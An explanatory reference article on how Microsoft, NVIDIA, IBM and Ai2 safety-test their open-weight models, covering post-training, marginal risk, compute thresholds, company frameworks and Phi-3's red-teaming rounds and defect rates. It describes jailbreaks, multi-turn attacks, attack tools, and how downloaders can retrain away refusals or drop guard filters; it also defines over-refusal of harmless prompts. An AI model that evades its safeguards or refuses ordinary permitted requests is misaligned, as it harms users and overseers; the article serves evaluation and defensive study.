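# Safety testing of open-weight models from Microsoft, NVIDIA, IBM and the Allen Institute for AI

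## The four developers, their models and how an open-weight release works

A large language model produces text one word fragment at a time by calculating what is likely to come next. Training sets the numbers used in this calculation, usually billions of them, which are called parameters or weights. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. The makers of closed models keep the weights private and, as Brodsky notes in *Inkling adds another name to open-weight AI*, usually require customers to use a hosted service.

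Safety testing of an open-weight model checks, before publication, whether the model will help someone do serious harm, produce abusive or badly wrong answers, or break its restrictions in response to prompts designed to get around them. American organisations that publish such models include Microsoft (the Phi family), the chip maker NVIDIA (Nemotron), IBM (Granite) and the Allen Institute for AI, or Ai2, a non-profit research institute (Olmo). Most of their models are small by present standards, and some fit on a phone.

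### Why each developer gives its weights away

Microsoft sells cloud computing and the Windows operating system, and small models are useful to both businesses. In 2025 it opened Phi-4-mini, a small Phi model built into its Edge browser, to web developers (Microsoft, 2026). Such a model runs on the visitor's own computer, so nobody pays for a server. Microsoft also offers Phi to paying customers on its cloud platform, Foundry, alongside models from other companies. Phi is partly advertising too. VentureBeat's *Microsoft built Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B to know when to think* describes a year-long campaign to prove that carefully engineered small models can compete with much larger ones.

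NVIDIA's stated case is about cost. An agent, meaning a model that carries out a long task by calling tools and other programs, may make thousands of model calls over several hours, most of them routine. NVIDIA therefore argues in *LLM Info*, a reference page on Nemotron from August 2026, that speed and cost per call matter more than a place at the top of a leaderboard. The company also has a commercial interest, since every chip on the page's list of supported hardware is its own.

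IBM sells software and services to large organisations. In *IBM Granite 4.0*, Soule and Bergmann present the Granite models as cheap, efficient parts for business systems and say they run on less expensive hardware than conventional models. IBM gives the weights to everyone, but only customers who run the models on watsonx.ai, IBM's own platform, get its uncapped cover against third-party intellectual-property claims over Granite's output.

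Ai2 has no such product to sell. Its *Open by design* (2026) argues that researchers without access to a model's weights, training data and methods can only study it as a black box. The US National Science Foundation and NVIDIA awarded Ai2 $152 million to build open AI infrastructure for science, so NVIDIA, which makes Nemotron, also partly funds Olmo.

### The main releases

Developers give a model's size as one or two parameter counts. A dense model uses all its parameters to produce each word fragment. A mixture-of-experts model has a router that picks a few blocks of parameters for each fragment, so its active count is much smaller than its total count. The total count determines how much memory a user needs, and the active count roughly determines how much computation each fragment takes. Where the table gives only one number, the model is dense or the developer states only a total.

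| Model | Date | Total parameters (active) | Intended use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Phi-3-mini | 2024 | 3.8B | Text tasks on phones and other small devices |
| Microsoft Phi-4 | January 2025 | 14B | General text tasks, mainly in English |
| Microsoft Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B | March 2026 | 15B | Charts, screenshots, maths and science problems |
| Microsoft Aion Instruct | November 2026 | 2.3B | Summaries, short texts and structured output on the user's device |
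| NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Nano | December 2025 | 30B (3B) | Sub-agents for debugging, summarising and retrieval |
| NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Super | March 2026 | 120B (12B) | Groups of agents that reason and call tools |
| NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | April 2026 | 30B (3B) | Video, audio, images and documents |
| NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Ultra | June 2026 | 550B (55B) | Planning and directing long tasks |
| NVIDIA Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety | June 2026 | 4B | Filtering text and images |
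| NVIDIA Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | August 2026 | 30B (3B) | Fast routine steps for always-on agents |
| IBM Granite 4.0-H-Small | Autumn 2025 | 32B (9B) | Multi-tool agents, customer support |
| IBM Granite 4.0-H-Tiny | Autumn 2025 | 7B (1B) | Fast local applications, function calls |
| IBM Granite 4.0-H-Micro and Micro | Autumn 2025 | 3B | Fast local applications, function calls |
| Ai2 Olmo 3 | November 2025 | 7B and 32B | Research, reasoning, chat and further training |
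| Ai2 Olmo 3.1 | December 2025 | 32B | Reasoning; chat and tool use |
| Ai2 Olmicro | November 2026 | 275M to 2.7B | Research into how models learn |

IBM followed Granite 4.0 with Granite 4.1 in spring 2026. For NVIDIA the table begins with the current generation.

The newest Phi model appears to be Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B, which joins an image-processing model to an earlier Phi model, according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft open-sources multimodal reasoning model with 15B parameters* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *Microsoft Ships Aion Instruct, a 2.3B Open Model*, reports that Aion Instruct, Microsoft's newest small model, has replaced Phi-4-mini in Edge and that Microsoft has published its weights on Hugging Face, the website where most developers post them. Aion Instruct belongs in the table as the successor to Phi, although Microsoft does not call it a Phi model.

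### Where the families stand

None of the four presents its open family as the strongest model available. In November 2026, Microsoft chose MAI Code 2, from a separate in-house line, for its comparison with GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, The Indian Express reports in *Microsoft takes on OpenAI and Anthropic with cheaper AI models, flexible licensing*. That line also includes MAI-Thinking-1, a trillion-parameter model that The Decoder's *Build 2026* (2026) places roughly level with DeepSeek V3.2. Microsoft claims that the newest Phi matches or outperforms systems many times its size, VentureBeat reports. Techzine's *Microsoft introduces open-source multimodal Phi-4 reasoning model* gives figures for a comparison with a model of similar size, in which the 15-billion-parameter Phi scored 17 percent higher than Google's Gemma 3 12B on a test of mathematics with images.

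Nemotron 3 Ultra is the exception in scale. NVIDIA markets it for "frontier reasoning" and reports that it solves between 65 and 70.4% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of bugs from real software projects. The score varies across five agent harnesses (the software that feeds a model its task and carries out its commands), so comparing single scores can mislead. NVIDIA acknowledges that most of its Nemotron figures are its own measurements, and that publishing the recipe for a test lets others repeat the result but does not make it independent.

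At least one outside group, Stanford's HELM project, has tested Granite. It used IFEval, which checks whether a model follows explicit instructions. Soule and Bergmann report that Granite-4.0-H-Small beat every open-weight model in the comparison except Llama 4 Maverick, which is more than twelve times its size. This is a good result, though IFEval measures a narrow skill. IBM recommends using Granite as a component alongside larger reasoning models.

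Ai2 makes its strongest claims when comparing its models with other fully open ones, where it has fewer rivals. Interconnects' *Olmo 3* goes further and calls the 32-billion-parameter version the best base model of its size. Ai2's *Olmo 3* reports more mixed results. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 32B, an older open-weight model, scored higher on most of the code tests and all of the multiple-choice science tests, while Olmo led on several reading comprehension tests.

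### From text predictor to assistant

In pre-training, a developer runs a huge amount of text through the model and adjusts its parameters so that it gets better at predicting the next fragment of text, or token. IBM used a dataset of 22 trillion tokens for Granite 4.0. Pre-training produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and has not been trained on which requests to decline.

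Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. It comes in three kinds, and Ai2 applies them to Olmo 3 in this order:

- Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on example prompts paired with the desired answers. For safety, some of the prompts are harmful and the desired answer is a refusal.
- Preference optimisation uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one of them marked better, and makes the better one more likely. The usual method in these families is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the model from the pairs directly and needs no separate model to score the answers.
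- Reinforcement learning has the model produce its own answers and rewards it according to a score. In mathematics a program can check the answer, while for safety the score often has to come from another model that judges whether the answer was acceptable.

Each training stage can change behaviour the model learned in an earlier one. After launching Olmo 3, Ai2 continued the reinforcement learning of its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model for another 21 days on 224 processors, and the resulting Olmo 3.1 gained more than 20 points on one test of instruction following. Training that changes one behaviour this much may well change others, so testers should not assume that the earlier version's safety scores still hold.

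A refusal is a response that declines a request, and a model's refusal rate is the share of harmful prompts it declines. Over-refusal is when the model declines a harmless prompt, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program, because it resembles a harmful one. Testers have to measure both, because a model that declined every prompt would have a perfect refusal rate but would be useless.

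Red teaming is testing by people or programs that try to make a model misbehave. A common tool is the jailbreak, a prompt written to get an answer that the model would normally refuse. In *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024), Microsoft describes several rounds of finding weaknesses through red teaming and addressing them with new training data, for both single questions and longer conversations.

Developers publish a model card with a model to state its uses, limits and test results. It may be the only safety document that a downloader opens. Microsoft's *Prompt API* refers web developers to the card for Phi-4-mini and cautions that Phi models can behave in "unfair, unreliable, or offensive" ways. According to Faisal, the card for Aion Instruct contains warnings about factual errors and weak multi-step reasoning. Such warnings help an honest developer choose a suitable model, but they do not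 stop a user who wants a harmful answer.

### Open weights and full openness

Outsiders can test the finished parameters of an open-weight model as much as they like, but they can't see what went into training it. A fully open model also comes with its training data, code and intermediate versions. Ai2 holds that "open weights alone aren't enough", and for Olmo 3 it publishes the data and the checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from pre-training through each stage of post-training. If the model refuses too little or too much, a researcher can look for the stage where the behaviour appeared and the training examples that produced it.

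Fully open releases now include large models. CNA's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* describes K2 Horizon, a family of models from the research institute IFM. The largest has 375 billion parameters, more than eleven times as many as the biggest Olmo 3. NVIDIA comes fairly close to full openness, having published more than 10 trillion tokens of pre-training data and about 50 million post-training samples alongside its weights. Microsoft licenses the weights of its MAI models to customers who want to adapt them, so it knows who receives the weights and has a contract with them, which it would not have with a public download.

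Ai2's fully open releases include checkpoints that help researchers trace a refusal, but some of these are base models not yet trained to refuse, and they are as easy to download as the finished assistant. A refusal test on the assistant therefore covers only part of the release. IBM also publishes base versions of its main Granite 4.0 models. Olmicro consists entirely of base models, which *Introducing Olmicro* (Wiggers, 2026) presents as material for research and experimentation.

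### What the developer can no longer do

Phi-4-mini is a useful example because Microsoft distributed it in two ways. Inside Edge, Microsoft controls which model runs, and in November 2026 it replaced Phi-4-mini with Aion Instruct. Windows works the same way, and Aion Instruct is to replace a related model there, Phi Silica. *Microsoft Aion Instruct* (Al-Joundi, 2026) tells most app developers that they don't need to do anything, because the change will happen behind the scenes. If testers found a dangerous fault in the built-in model, Microsoft could send out a fix the same way.

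An open-weight release is irreversible in the sense that the developer cannot change or recall the copies people have downloaded. Microsoft can delete Phi-4-mini's page on Hugging Face, which stops new downloads from that address, but existing copies keep working and their owners can pass them on. A corrected version reaches only the users who choose to install it, and someone who finds the fault useful has good reason not to.

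The developer also can no longer see how people use the model. The operator of a hosted service can look at incoming prompts, notice a new jailbreak and close an account. Ollama, a company whose software runs open models on personal computers, advertises the lack of this oversight as an advantage. In *all aboard open models* (2026), its founders promise "no permission, API key, or expensive server hardware" and data that never has to leave the machine. This benefits a hospital with confidential records, but it also means that the developer learns about misuse late, if at all.

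Anyone who has the weights can then post-train the model again on examples in which the assistant complies, which can weaken or remove the refusals the developer trained into it. This doesn't require bypassing any protection, because adaptation is one of the main reasons developers publish weights. NVIDIA supplies recipes for retraining Nemotron, both in full and with LoRA, a method that needs less computing power because it trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. Ai2 invites users to take Olmo 3 from any stage of its training and develop it in their own way.

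Filters outside the model are even easier to lose, because a person can run the published weights without installing one. A guard model, such as Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety, is a separate model that classifies prompts or answers as safe or unsafe. Nemotron's covers 24 categories of content in 12 languages. Faisal reports that Microsoft plans to pair the Windows version of Aion Instruct with a content-moderation model. Microsoft can require every answer in Windows to pass through that filter, so results from testing the model and filter together apply to the Windows product, not to the downloaded weights alone.

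Testers therefore have to cover more than the developer's intended use, because it no longer limits what people do with the model. OpenAI made gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models, to classify content against a written policy. Although the models were not meant for conversation, OpenAI tested them in it because, as its *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* explains, they are open and someone could use them that way. The same reasoning applies to a Granite model for customer support or a Nemotron model for summarising documents.

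## Deciding how much testing a release needs

Testing a release could take an afternoon or several months. Ai2's smallest Olmicro model has 275 million parameters, so asking weapons specialists to examine it would waste their time. Nemotron 3 Ultra can direct long tasks with tools, so running only one list of offensive prompts against it would miss most of what it can do. Regulators accept that the effort should vary with the risk. The UK government wrote *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* for developers of the most capable systems, and does not expect lower-risk organisations to consider the same range of measures.

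Developers and lawmakers have to estimate a model's risk before anyone has tested for it, so they estimate it from a comparison with what people can already download, the amount of computation used in training, or a risk category that the company assigns. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists the reversibility of a deployment among the factors that affect when to assess a model. Nobody can reverse the publication of weights, so any test that might change the release decision has to finish before the upload.

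### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk a release adds to what existing models and public information already allow. In *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training*, Microsoft argues that publishing Phi-3 has no "meaningful impact on marginal risk" because larger, more advanced models and other open information are already available. It also judges that the benefits of open research outweigh the risks specific to Phi-3. The marginal-risk argument is sound if people can already get the same help elsewhere, because withholding one more source would then protect nobody. Microsoft states that premise as a belief, but a tester could measure it.

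To prove it, the tester would have to pick a specific harm and a specific kind of user, such as someone with no technical training who wants to write phishing messages in Dutch to trick people into giving away passwords. The tester lists what this person can use today, such as a search engine, a hosted chatbot that may refuse, and the best open-weight models that run on the same computer. People then attempt the same task with each of these and with the new model. They get equal time and make equal efforts to get round refusals, including retraining a model if its weights are available. The claim holds if users of the new model do not outperform the others by more than a margin the tester fixed in advance, and if the new model doesn't make the task much cheaper.

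Microsoft made part of such a comparison when its red team ran the same tests on Gemma-7B, Mixtral-8x7B and a Llama 3 model. But the argument depends on larger and more advanced models, and Gemma and Llama are close to Phi-3 in size. The red team also looked for harmful content and did not measure how much an answer would help someone cause harm. Some of the larger models available in 2024, such as GPT-4, were hosted services, which don't replace a private copy of Phi-3-mini for someone who wants to hide what they are doing.

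Microsoft's conclusion is still probably right about help with weapons, because the company rates Phi-3-mini as competitive with GPT-3.5, which was well behind the leading models by then. The conclusion is less convincing for misuse that depends on volume. Microsoft lists fraud, spam and malware as possible misuses, and a spammer needs text that is free, private and fast to produce more than expert knowledge.

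Speed matters for larger models too. In *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA reports accuracy on par with three other large open-weight models, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen 3.5. In a test with long outputs, Ultra generated 5.9, 4.8 and 1.6 times as much text as they did, respectively, in the same time. Although Ultra adds very little in accuracy, someone whose attack needs thousands of automated attempts might get several times as many from the same hardware.

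Every developer can use the marginal-risk argument, because each can point to somebody else's release. Suppose company A publishes a model slightly stronger than any before it. Company B then releases a slightly stronger one and points to A, and company C does the same and points to B. Each can truthfully report a small step. After ten such steps, anyone can download a model far more dangerous than A's, and no company has accounted for the total increase in risk. In its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum describes a "baselining challenge" and calls it an open question that shared industry practice may help to resolve.

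The objection doesn't make B's claim false, because A's weights are public and B can't recall them by keeping its own model private. But it does mean that B should also compare its model with a fixed baseline, such as what a person could do with public information and the open models available on a set date. B should publish both differences. If the difference from the latest rival stays near zero while the difference from the fixed baseline keeps growing, the developers are raising the risk together. The next release then needs deeper testing, even if it looks similar to its rivals. B should also compare its model only with a rival that somebody has tested thoroughly, because an untested model can't provide evidence that B's is safe.

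An open-weight developer can fairly easily compare its model with open-weight rivals by downloading them and running the same tests. If it claims low marginal risk without doing so, it is assuming the result. The four developers will often be tempted to make that assumption, since most of their models have a stronger open-weight rival.

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), the company's policy for its most capable models, uses the idea better. Microsoft considers a model's marginal uplift over available tools, including open-weight models, alongside capability tests rather than in place of them.

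### Training compute

Lawmakers have mostly relied on a number that a developer can work out before running any test. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A common estimate is:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations training takes per active parameter for each token. The model uses two to process the token, multiplying the parameter by an input and adding the result to a running sum. Working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more. In a mixture-of-experts model, only the active parameters count.

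Nemotron 3 Ultra has 55 billion active parameters, and NVIDIA pre-trained it on 20 trillion tokens. Its estimated training compute is therefore 6 × (55 × 10⁹) × (20 × 10¹²), or 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports 25 trillion tokens for each of the smaller Nemotron models.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated FLOP | Share of 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 55B | 20T | 6.6 × 10²⁴ | 66% |
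| Nemotron 3 Super | 12B | 25T | 1.8 × 10²⁴ | 18% |
| Granite 4.0-H-Small | 9B | 22T | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 12% |
| Olmo 3 32B | 32B | 5.5T | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 11% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 3B | 25T | 4.5 × 10²³ | 5% |

The Granite figure assumes that IBM trained on its 22-trillion-token dataset once. The Olmo figure covers the main data mix named in the European Open Source AI Index's *OLMo*. Including two further mixes of 100 billion tokens each would raise it by less than 4 percent.

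Microsoft's *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* gives model sizes but no token counts. By the formula, though, a model with 14 billion parameters, the size of Phi-3-medium and Phi-4, would need about 119 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly five times as many as NVIDIA used for Nemotron 3 Super.

The EU AI Act sets two thresholds for training compute, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Above 10²³ FLOP, developers of general-purpose models must meet transparency obligations and comply with copyright law. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the law currently presumes that a model poses systemic risk, and its developer must also make sure that it is safe and secure. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and New York's RAISE Act use a higher threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, about fifteen times Ultra's training compute. On these estimates, the EU requires at most transparency and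 copyright compliance for the five models in the table, and none reaches the threshold in the two state laws. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) points out that the EU's upper threshold may change.

The formula leaves out much of Ultra's training. After the 20 trillion tokens, NVIDIA trained the model further to handle very long texts, then applied supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It also trained more than ten specialised teacher models and used them to correct Ultra's own answers token by token. All this would have to add 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about half the pre-training compute, to bring the total to 10²⁵. An evaluator should therefore ask NVIDIA for a full count before treating Ultra as safely below the EU threshold. Super is a much easier case, since its total would have to be more than five times the estimate to reach the threshold.

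Even a full count of training computation would be a weak guide to what these models can do. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model to imitate a "teacher" model, which is often stronger. The student benefits from the computation that went into the teacher, but a count of the student's own training leaves it out. Similarly, NVIDIA used Alibaba's Qwen3 models to write questions, summaries and rephrasings for Ultra's training data. The formula counts the computation used in training Ultra on this synthetic text, but not the computation used to train Qwen3.

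One NVIDIA experiment produced a large gain with little extra compute. Researchers took a version of Nemotron 3 Nano already trained on 14.9 trillion tokens and trained it on another 100 billion, less than 1 percent more. The additional training included new legal data, and the model's average score on LegalBench, a collection of legal tasks, rose from 64.6 to 74.7. Training this short would add almost nothing to the total measured against a compute threshold, yet a similar gain from chemistry or hacking data would matter much more for safety.

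Small models can also do better than their size suggests. Microsoft reports that Phi-3-mini scored 69% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, close to the score of the much larger Mixtral 8x7B. The company credits earlier research showing that carefully selected and synthetic data can make small models perform well.

Compute is still useful as an early warning because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts. A planned run near a legal threshold is a good reason to book expert testers. A short capability test is still worth running when the compute figure is low, especially for a distilled model.

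### What Microsoft and NVIDIA require of less capable models

Microsoft screens its most advanced models several times, from pre-training until just before deployment, using benchmarks of general abilities such as scientific reasoning, planning and software engineering. Models that score well get a deeper assessment, which includes tests for dangerous capabilities and ends in a rating of low, medium, high or critical risk. Senior executives or their delegates make the final decision on whether to deploy. If Microsoft finds a risk it can't reduce enough, it promises to pause development and deployment.

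A model enters this process if it falls under the frontier rules of laws such as the EU AI Act and the two American state acts. Microsoft aligned its scope with these laws in February 2026, so its own threshold now depends largely on their compute limits. By the arithmetic above, no Phi model in the main table of releases comes near those limits.

For less capable models, Microsoft relies on its AI governance programme, which applies to everything it develops. In its submission to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, Microsoft describes this programme as "relevant evaluation" followed by measures that bring the overall risk to "an appropriate level". This leaves the amount of testing open. The teams behind Phi may test thoroughly under the programme, but neither description commits them to a particular test or pass mark.

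Retraining could bring a small model into the stricter process. Microsoft also screens any model that it fine-tunes with more than a third of the compute that went into the base model. Because the limit is relative, a small model reaches it with little compute. Read literally, the rule would cover a heavily retrained Phi even if the original was exempt, although Microsoft may have had larger models in mind.

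NVIDIA scores each model from 1 to 5 on its intended use, capabilities and autonomy, and the highest score sets the model's risk level (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025, *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*). It does not rely on compute thresholds, and Simkin, Pope and colleagues consider these factors a better proxy for risk than compute.

| Risk level | Examples of what puts a model there | What NVIDIA requires |
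|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Retail, education, text generation | Engineers document the evaluation results |
| 3 | Healthcare, robotics, molecule discovery | Engineers document results and safeguards, with periodic review |
| 4 | Defence, many distinct capabilities, autonomous agents under human oversight | A detailed risk assessment and a business unit leader's approval |
| 5 | Many undefined capabilities, autonomous agents that need no user approval | A detailed risk assessment and an independent committee's approval |

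This approach has an advantage over Microsoft's, because a small model can get close attention if its use is risky. It also suits Nemotron, since an agent that acts without approval can do damage that a text generator can't. On a plain reading, Ultra belongs at level 4 or 5 regardless of its compute, because NVIDIA recommends it for long-running autonomous tasks. A Nemotron model meant only for summarising could stay at level 2, where engineers just have to record the results.

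Some of NVIDIA's stricter measures, including planned stress tests against extreme scenarios, apply only to frontier models. Simkin and colleagues define a frontier model as one that exceeds the capabilities of the most advanced existing models, and they report that NVIDIA had none in development. A model that only equals the best doesn't qualify, and rival releases raise the threshold, as they do with marginal risk. NVIDIA claims that Ultra matches other open models, which would keep it outside the definition. The stress tests may therefore never apply to a Nemotron model.

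NVIDIA's method of scoring individual hazards also needs adjusting for downloadable models. It multiplies likelihood, severity and observability (how hard a hazard is to detect and predict) to get a score from 1 to 64. In a sample entry for disinformation, the score falls from 49 to 5 after the developer blocks toxic prompts, limits the rate of requests and adds a hidden watermark. The 49 must be illustrative, because the values in NVIDIA's own scoring table can't multiply to it. The prompt filter and the rate limit don't apply to someone who runs the model on their own computer. Simkin and colleagues acknowledge that a downloadable model offers fewer opportunities to reduce risk, so an evaluator should start from the score calculated without any safeguards that a user can remove.

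NVIDIA singles out a scan with Garak as a priority for models before release. Garak is an open-source program that runs a large collection of known attacks against a model. A small release can use it as a minimum test that needs few resources, though the scan reveals little about harms the collection doesn't cover.

Weak frameworks are common in the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored companies' policies on four dimensions, and the median score on each was between 16 and 21 percent. On risk governance, which covers who is responsible for decisions, the median was 20 percent and the highest level of commitment found among the companies was 75 percent.

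### Which developers signed the voluntary commitments

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, in France. According to the UK government's announcement, they also agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't sufficiently reduce its risks. IBM and Microsoft were among the 16, and NVIDIA joined in February 2025, according to MLex (2025). Ai2 is not among the original signatories or the additions that MLex names.

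The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI lets developers show that they comply with the AI Act. Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that Microsoft and IBM were among the first 26 companies to sign. The European Commission lists both as signatories in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, but not NVIDIA or Ai2. It warns that new signatures may take time to appear.

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, lists twelve published policies for frontier models.

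| Developer | Seoul commitments | EU code of practice | Policy on METR's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Signed May 2024 | Signed | Yes |
| NVIDIA | Signed February 2025 | Not listed | Yes |
| IBM | Signed May 2024 | Signed | No |
| Ai2 | Not listed | Not listed | No |

METR did not count an IBM policy among the twelve on its list, but IBM may still have published something in response to Seoul.

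These signatures are limited evidence about the safety testing of the four open families. The Seoul commitments concern frontier models. The EU code's safety and security chapter applies only to developers of models with systemic risk, which currently means models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. On the estimate above, Granite 4.0-H-Small used about an eighth of that, so IBM's signature doesn't commit it to any particular safety test of the model. The lack of a signature from Ai2 doesn't show that it tests less than the others.

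The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is still a useful guide to matching the amount of testing to the risk. Developers run lighter evaluations, such as automated tests, at points they choose in advance, which can depend on training compute, the stage of development or a change in who has access. If the results are worrying, they run broader or deeper tests. They must carry out a full assessment at least before the model goes on the market, but they needn't repeat earlier work that still fits the risk. A small developer could do the same for a model far below the legal threshold.

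The code also requires less of developers who can show that a model is about as safe as an existing one. According to the *Overview of the Code of Practice*, they need not publish summaries of their safety framework and model report if the model meets the criteria for "similarly safe or safer". Wikipedia's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* adds that such a model can be exempt from independent external evaluation, and that comparable benchmark results are part of the evidence that a model qualifies.

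This is the marginal-risk argument, except that the developer has to produce evidence about the two models and can't simply point to similar models already on the market. It makes sense for a new version that differs little from the last. An evaluator should compare an open-weight release with another open-weight model, because benchmark scores don't reflect the control that a hosted model's operator keeps.

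### Four questions to ask about a release

Comparisons, compute and company categories can guide how much testing to do, but none of them is sufficient to show whether a release was tested enough. The four questions below are this reference's own test and do not come from any law or company policy.

Testing should grow with a model's capability and with its reach, which is how many people can use it, on what hardware and in which languages. A developer that adds tool use, images or a new language should add tests for it, as Microsoft did when Phi-3.5 gained more languages. Reach can also grow while the model stays the same. If a company builds a small model into a popular browser, a rare fault will affect many more people than it did when the model was only available on a research page.

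*Did it cover harms the model could plausibly add?* A tester should begin with what the model does well and who would find it useful, because even a long list of offensive prompts can miss the likely harms. Tests of a Nemotron agent that calls tools should cover harmful actions as well as harmful answers. Tests of a Granite model in customer support should check whether it leaks a customer's data or invents a refund policy. A developer can reasonably skip weapons tests for a very small base model if a quick check shows that it can't answer ordinary chemistry questions.

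*Could a bad result have stopped the release?* Someone has to decide beforehand what result would be bad enough, and the result has to reach a person who can delay publication. Otherwise, even a long and careful evaluation is a token test, because the model would have come out anyway. At NVIDIA's levels 4 and 5, a business leader or committee can withhold approval, while at levels 1 and 2 the stated duty is only to document results. Picking the best of several release candidates isn't enough, since the best one may still be unsafe. Good evidence would be a pass mark set in advance, a rejected candidate or a postponed launch.

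Outsiders often need an agreement with the developer to test a closed model. ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* describes such agreements with government institutes in the United States and Britain. Open weights remove that obstacle, but to repeat the developer's own test, an outsider also needs the prompts, settings, scoring method and exact model version. If a developer publishes only a refusal rate, an outsider can measure another refusal rate but can't tell whether the two tests made the same requests.

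## Testing and retraining in rounds: Microsoft's Phi models

Microsoft tested Phi-3, retrained it on what the tests had found and tested it again, repeating what it calls a "break-fix" cycle several times. A developer that tests a model only once, just before release, may have no time to fix the problems it finds. *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* describes the cycle for Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion parameters), Phi-3-small (7 billion) and Phi-3-medium (14 billion). For the Phi-4 models, Microsoft covers safety in a short section of each general technical report, so the Phi-3 paper is the best source on how the method works.

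### The five stages of a round

Microsoft began each round by collecting training examples. It took public datasets about helpful and harmless answers, used GPT-4 to write new answers to some of the prompts, and converted other material into instructions. It also made its own examples to address weaknesses that the red team had found in Phi-3.

In post-training, the next step, Microsoft mixed the safety examples with its ordinary training examples in both supervised fine-tuning and DPO. If the red team found that the model writes convincing phishing emails, for instance, the new example would be a request for such an email, with a refusal as the desired answer (in fine-tuning) or the preferred one (in DPO). Microsoft used whichever method worked better for each risk.

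The third stage is benchmark testing. Microsoft ran safety tests on every checkpoint, and also ran general quality tests because safety training can make a model less useful. It trained several versions on different mixes of data, alternating between training and testing until it had a shortlist of versions it might publish. It sent only these release candidates to the red team.

Microsoft's AI Red Team, a central group that works separately from the people who post-train the models, attacks the candidates and reports what it finds. In the last stage, Microsoft combines those findings with the benchmark results into a list of weaknesses and uses it to choose the training examples for the next round. In the phishing example, the next candidate should refuse to write the email but still explain how to recognise phishing.

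Because the red team was separate from the trainers, its tests could find harms the trainers had overlooked, as its harm categories came from a company-wide standard and didn't always match those in the training data. However, the red team is still part of the company that wants to release the model.

Microsoft doesn't report how many rounds it ran or what result would have ended them. It describes choosing "the best candidate for release" but gives no pass mark. Anyone copying the method should write down a stopping rule before the first round. Otherwise, the rounds may end on the launch date. The rule should also set the number of test attempts, because a model that gives no harmful answer in 100 attempts could still have a true failure rate as high as about 3%.

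### What the red team tried

The red team sorted its attacks by the skill of the imagined attacker and the length of the exchange.

| | One prompt | Several turns |
|---|---|---|
| Low-skilled adversary | Asks directly for harmful content | An attacking model keeps asking for harmful content |
| Intermediate adversary | Disguises the request or adds a publicly known jailbreak | A human tester leads up to the request gradually |

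The grid is useful because a model can pass in one cell and fail in another. It might refuse every direct request but comply with a harmful one in the fifth turn of a conversation. An average over all four cells could hide that failure if it included many easy direct requests.

To test more widely, the red team used PyRIT, an open-source program that writes prompts, disguises them, runs whole conversations and scores the answers. The testers then checked the scores by hand and corrected any errors. Smaller teams would benefit from the same check, since a model that grades answers can misclassify a long refusal as help, or help as a refusal.

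Microsoft based the two adversaries on the most common ways users might get harmful content out of a model. That makes sense for a hosted chatbot, where each user has to get past the refusals alone. With open weights, one skilled person can remove the refusals and share the altered copy with unskilled people, and the grid does not include an adversary who does this.

The tests covered current events, phishing and cybersecurity, fairness and bias, hate speech, sexual content and violence. The red team also tested rival models, but the paper doesn't report those results, so readers can't tell whether Phi-3 held up better or worse under expert attack. They can compare the models only on benchmarks.

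### The internal conversation benchmark

In Microsoft's main benchmark for Phi-3, GPT-4 plays a hostile user over several turns and grades the model's answers from 0 (no harm) to 7 (severe harm). The defect rate is the share of samples graded at or above a set threshold. The threshold is 1 for jailbreaks and for providing protected content, such as books or song lyrics, and 3 for continuing or summarising harmful text.

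| Model | Protected content | Continuing harmful text | Summarising harmful text | Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 24.0% | 0.7% | 10.0% | 12.3% |
| Phi-3-small | 25.3% | 0.3% | 11.0% | 10.7% |
| Phi-3-medium | 25.1% | 1.0% | 11.2% | 11.1% |
| Phi-2 | 24.0% | 2.9% | 14.4% | 15.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 56.2% | 2.6% | 22.3% | 15.6% |
| Gemma 7B | 38.3% | 1.3% | 10.3% | 11.4% |
| Llama-3-Instruct 8B | 37.3% | 1.3% | 8.2% | 13.0% |

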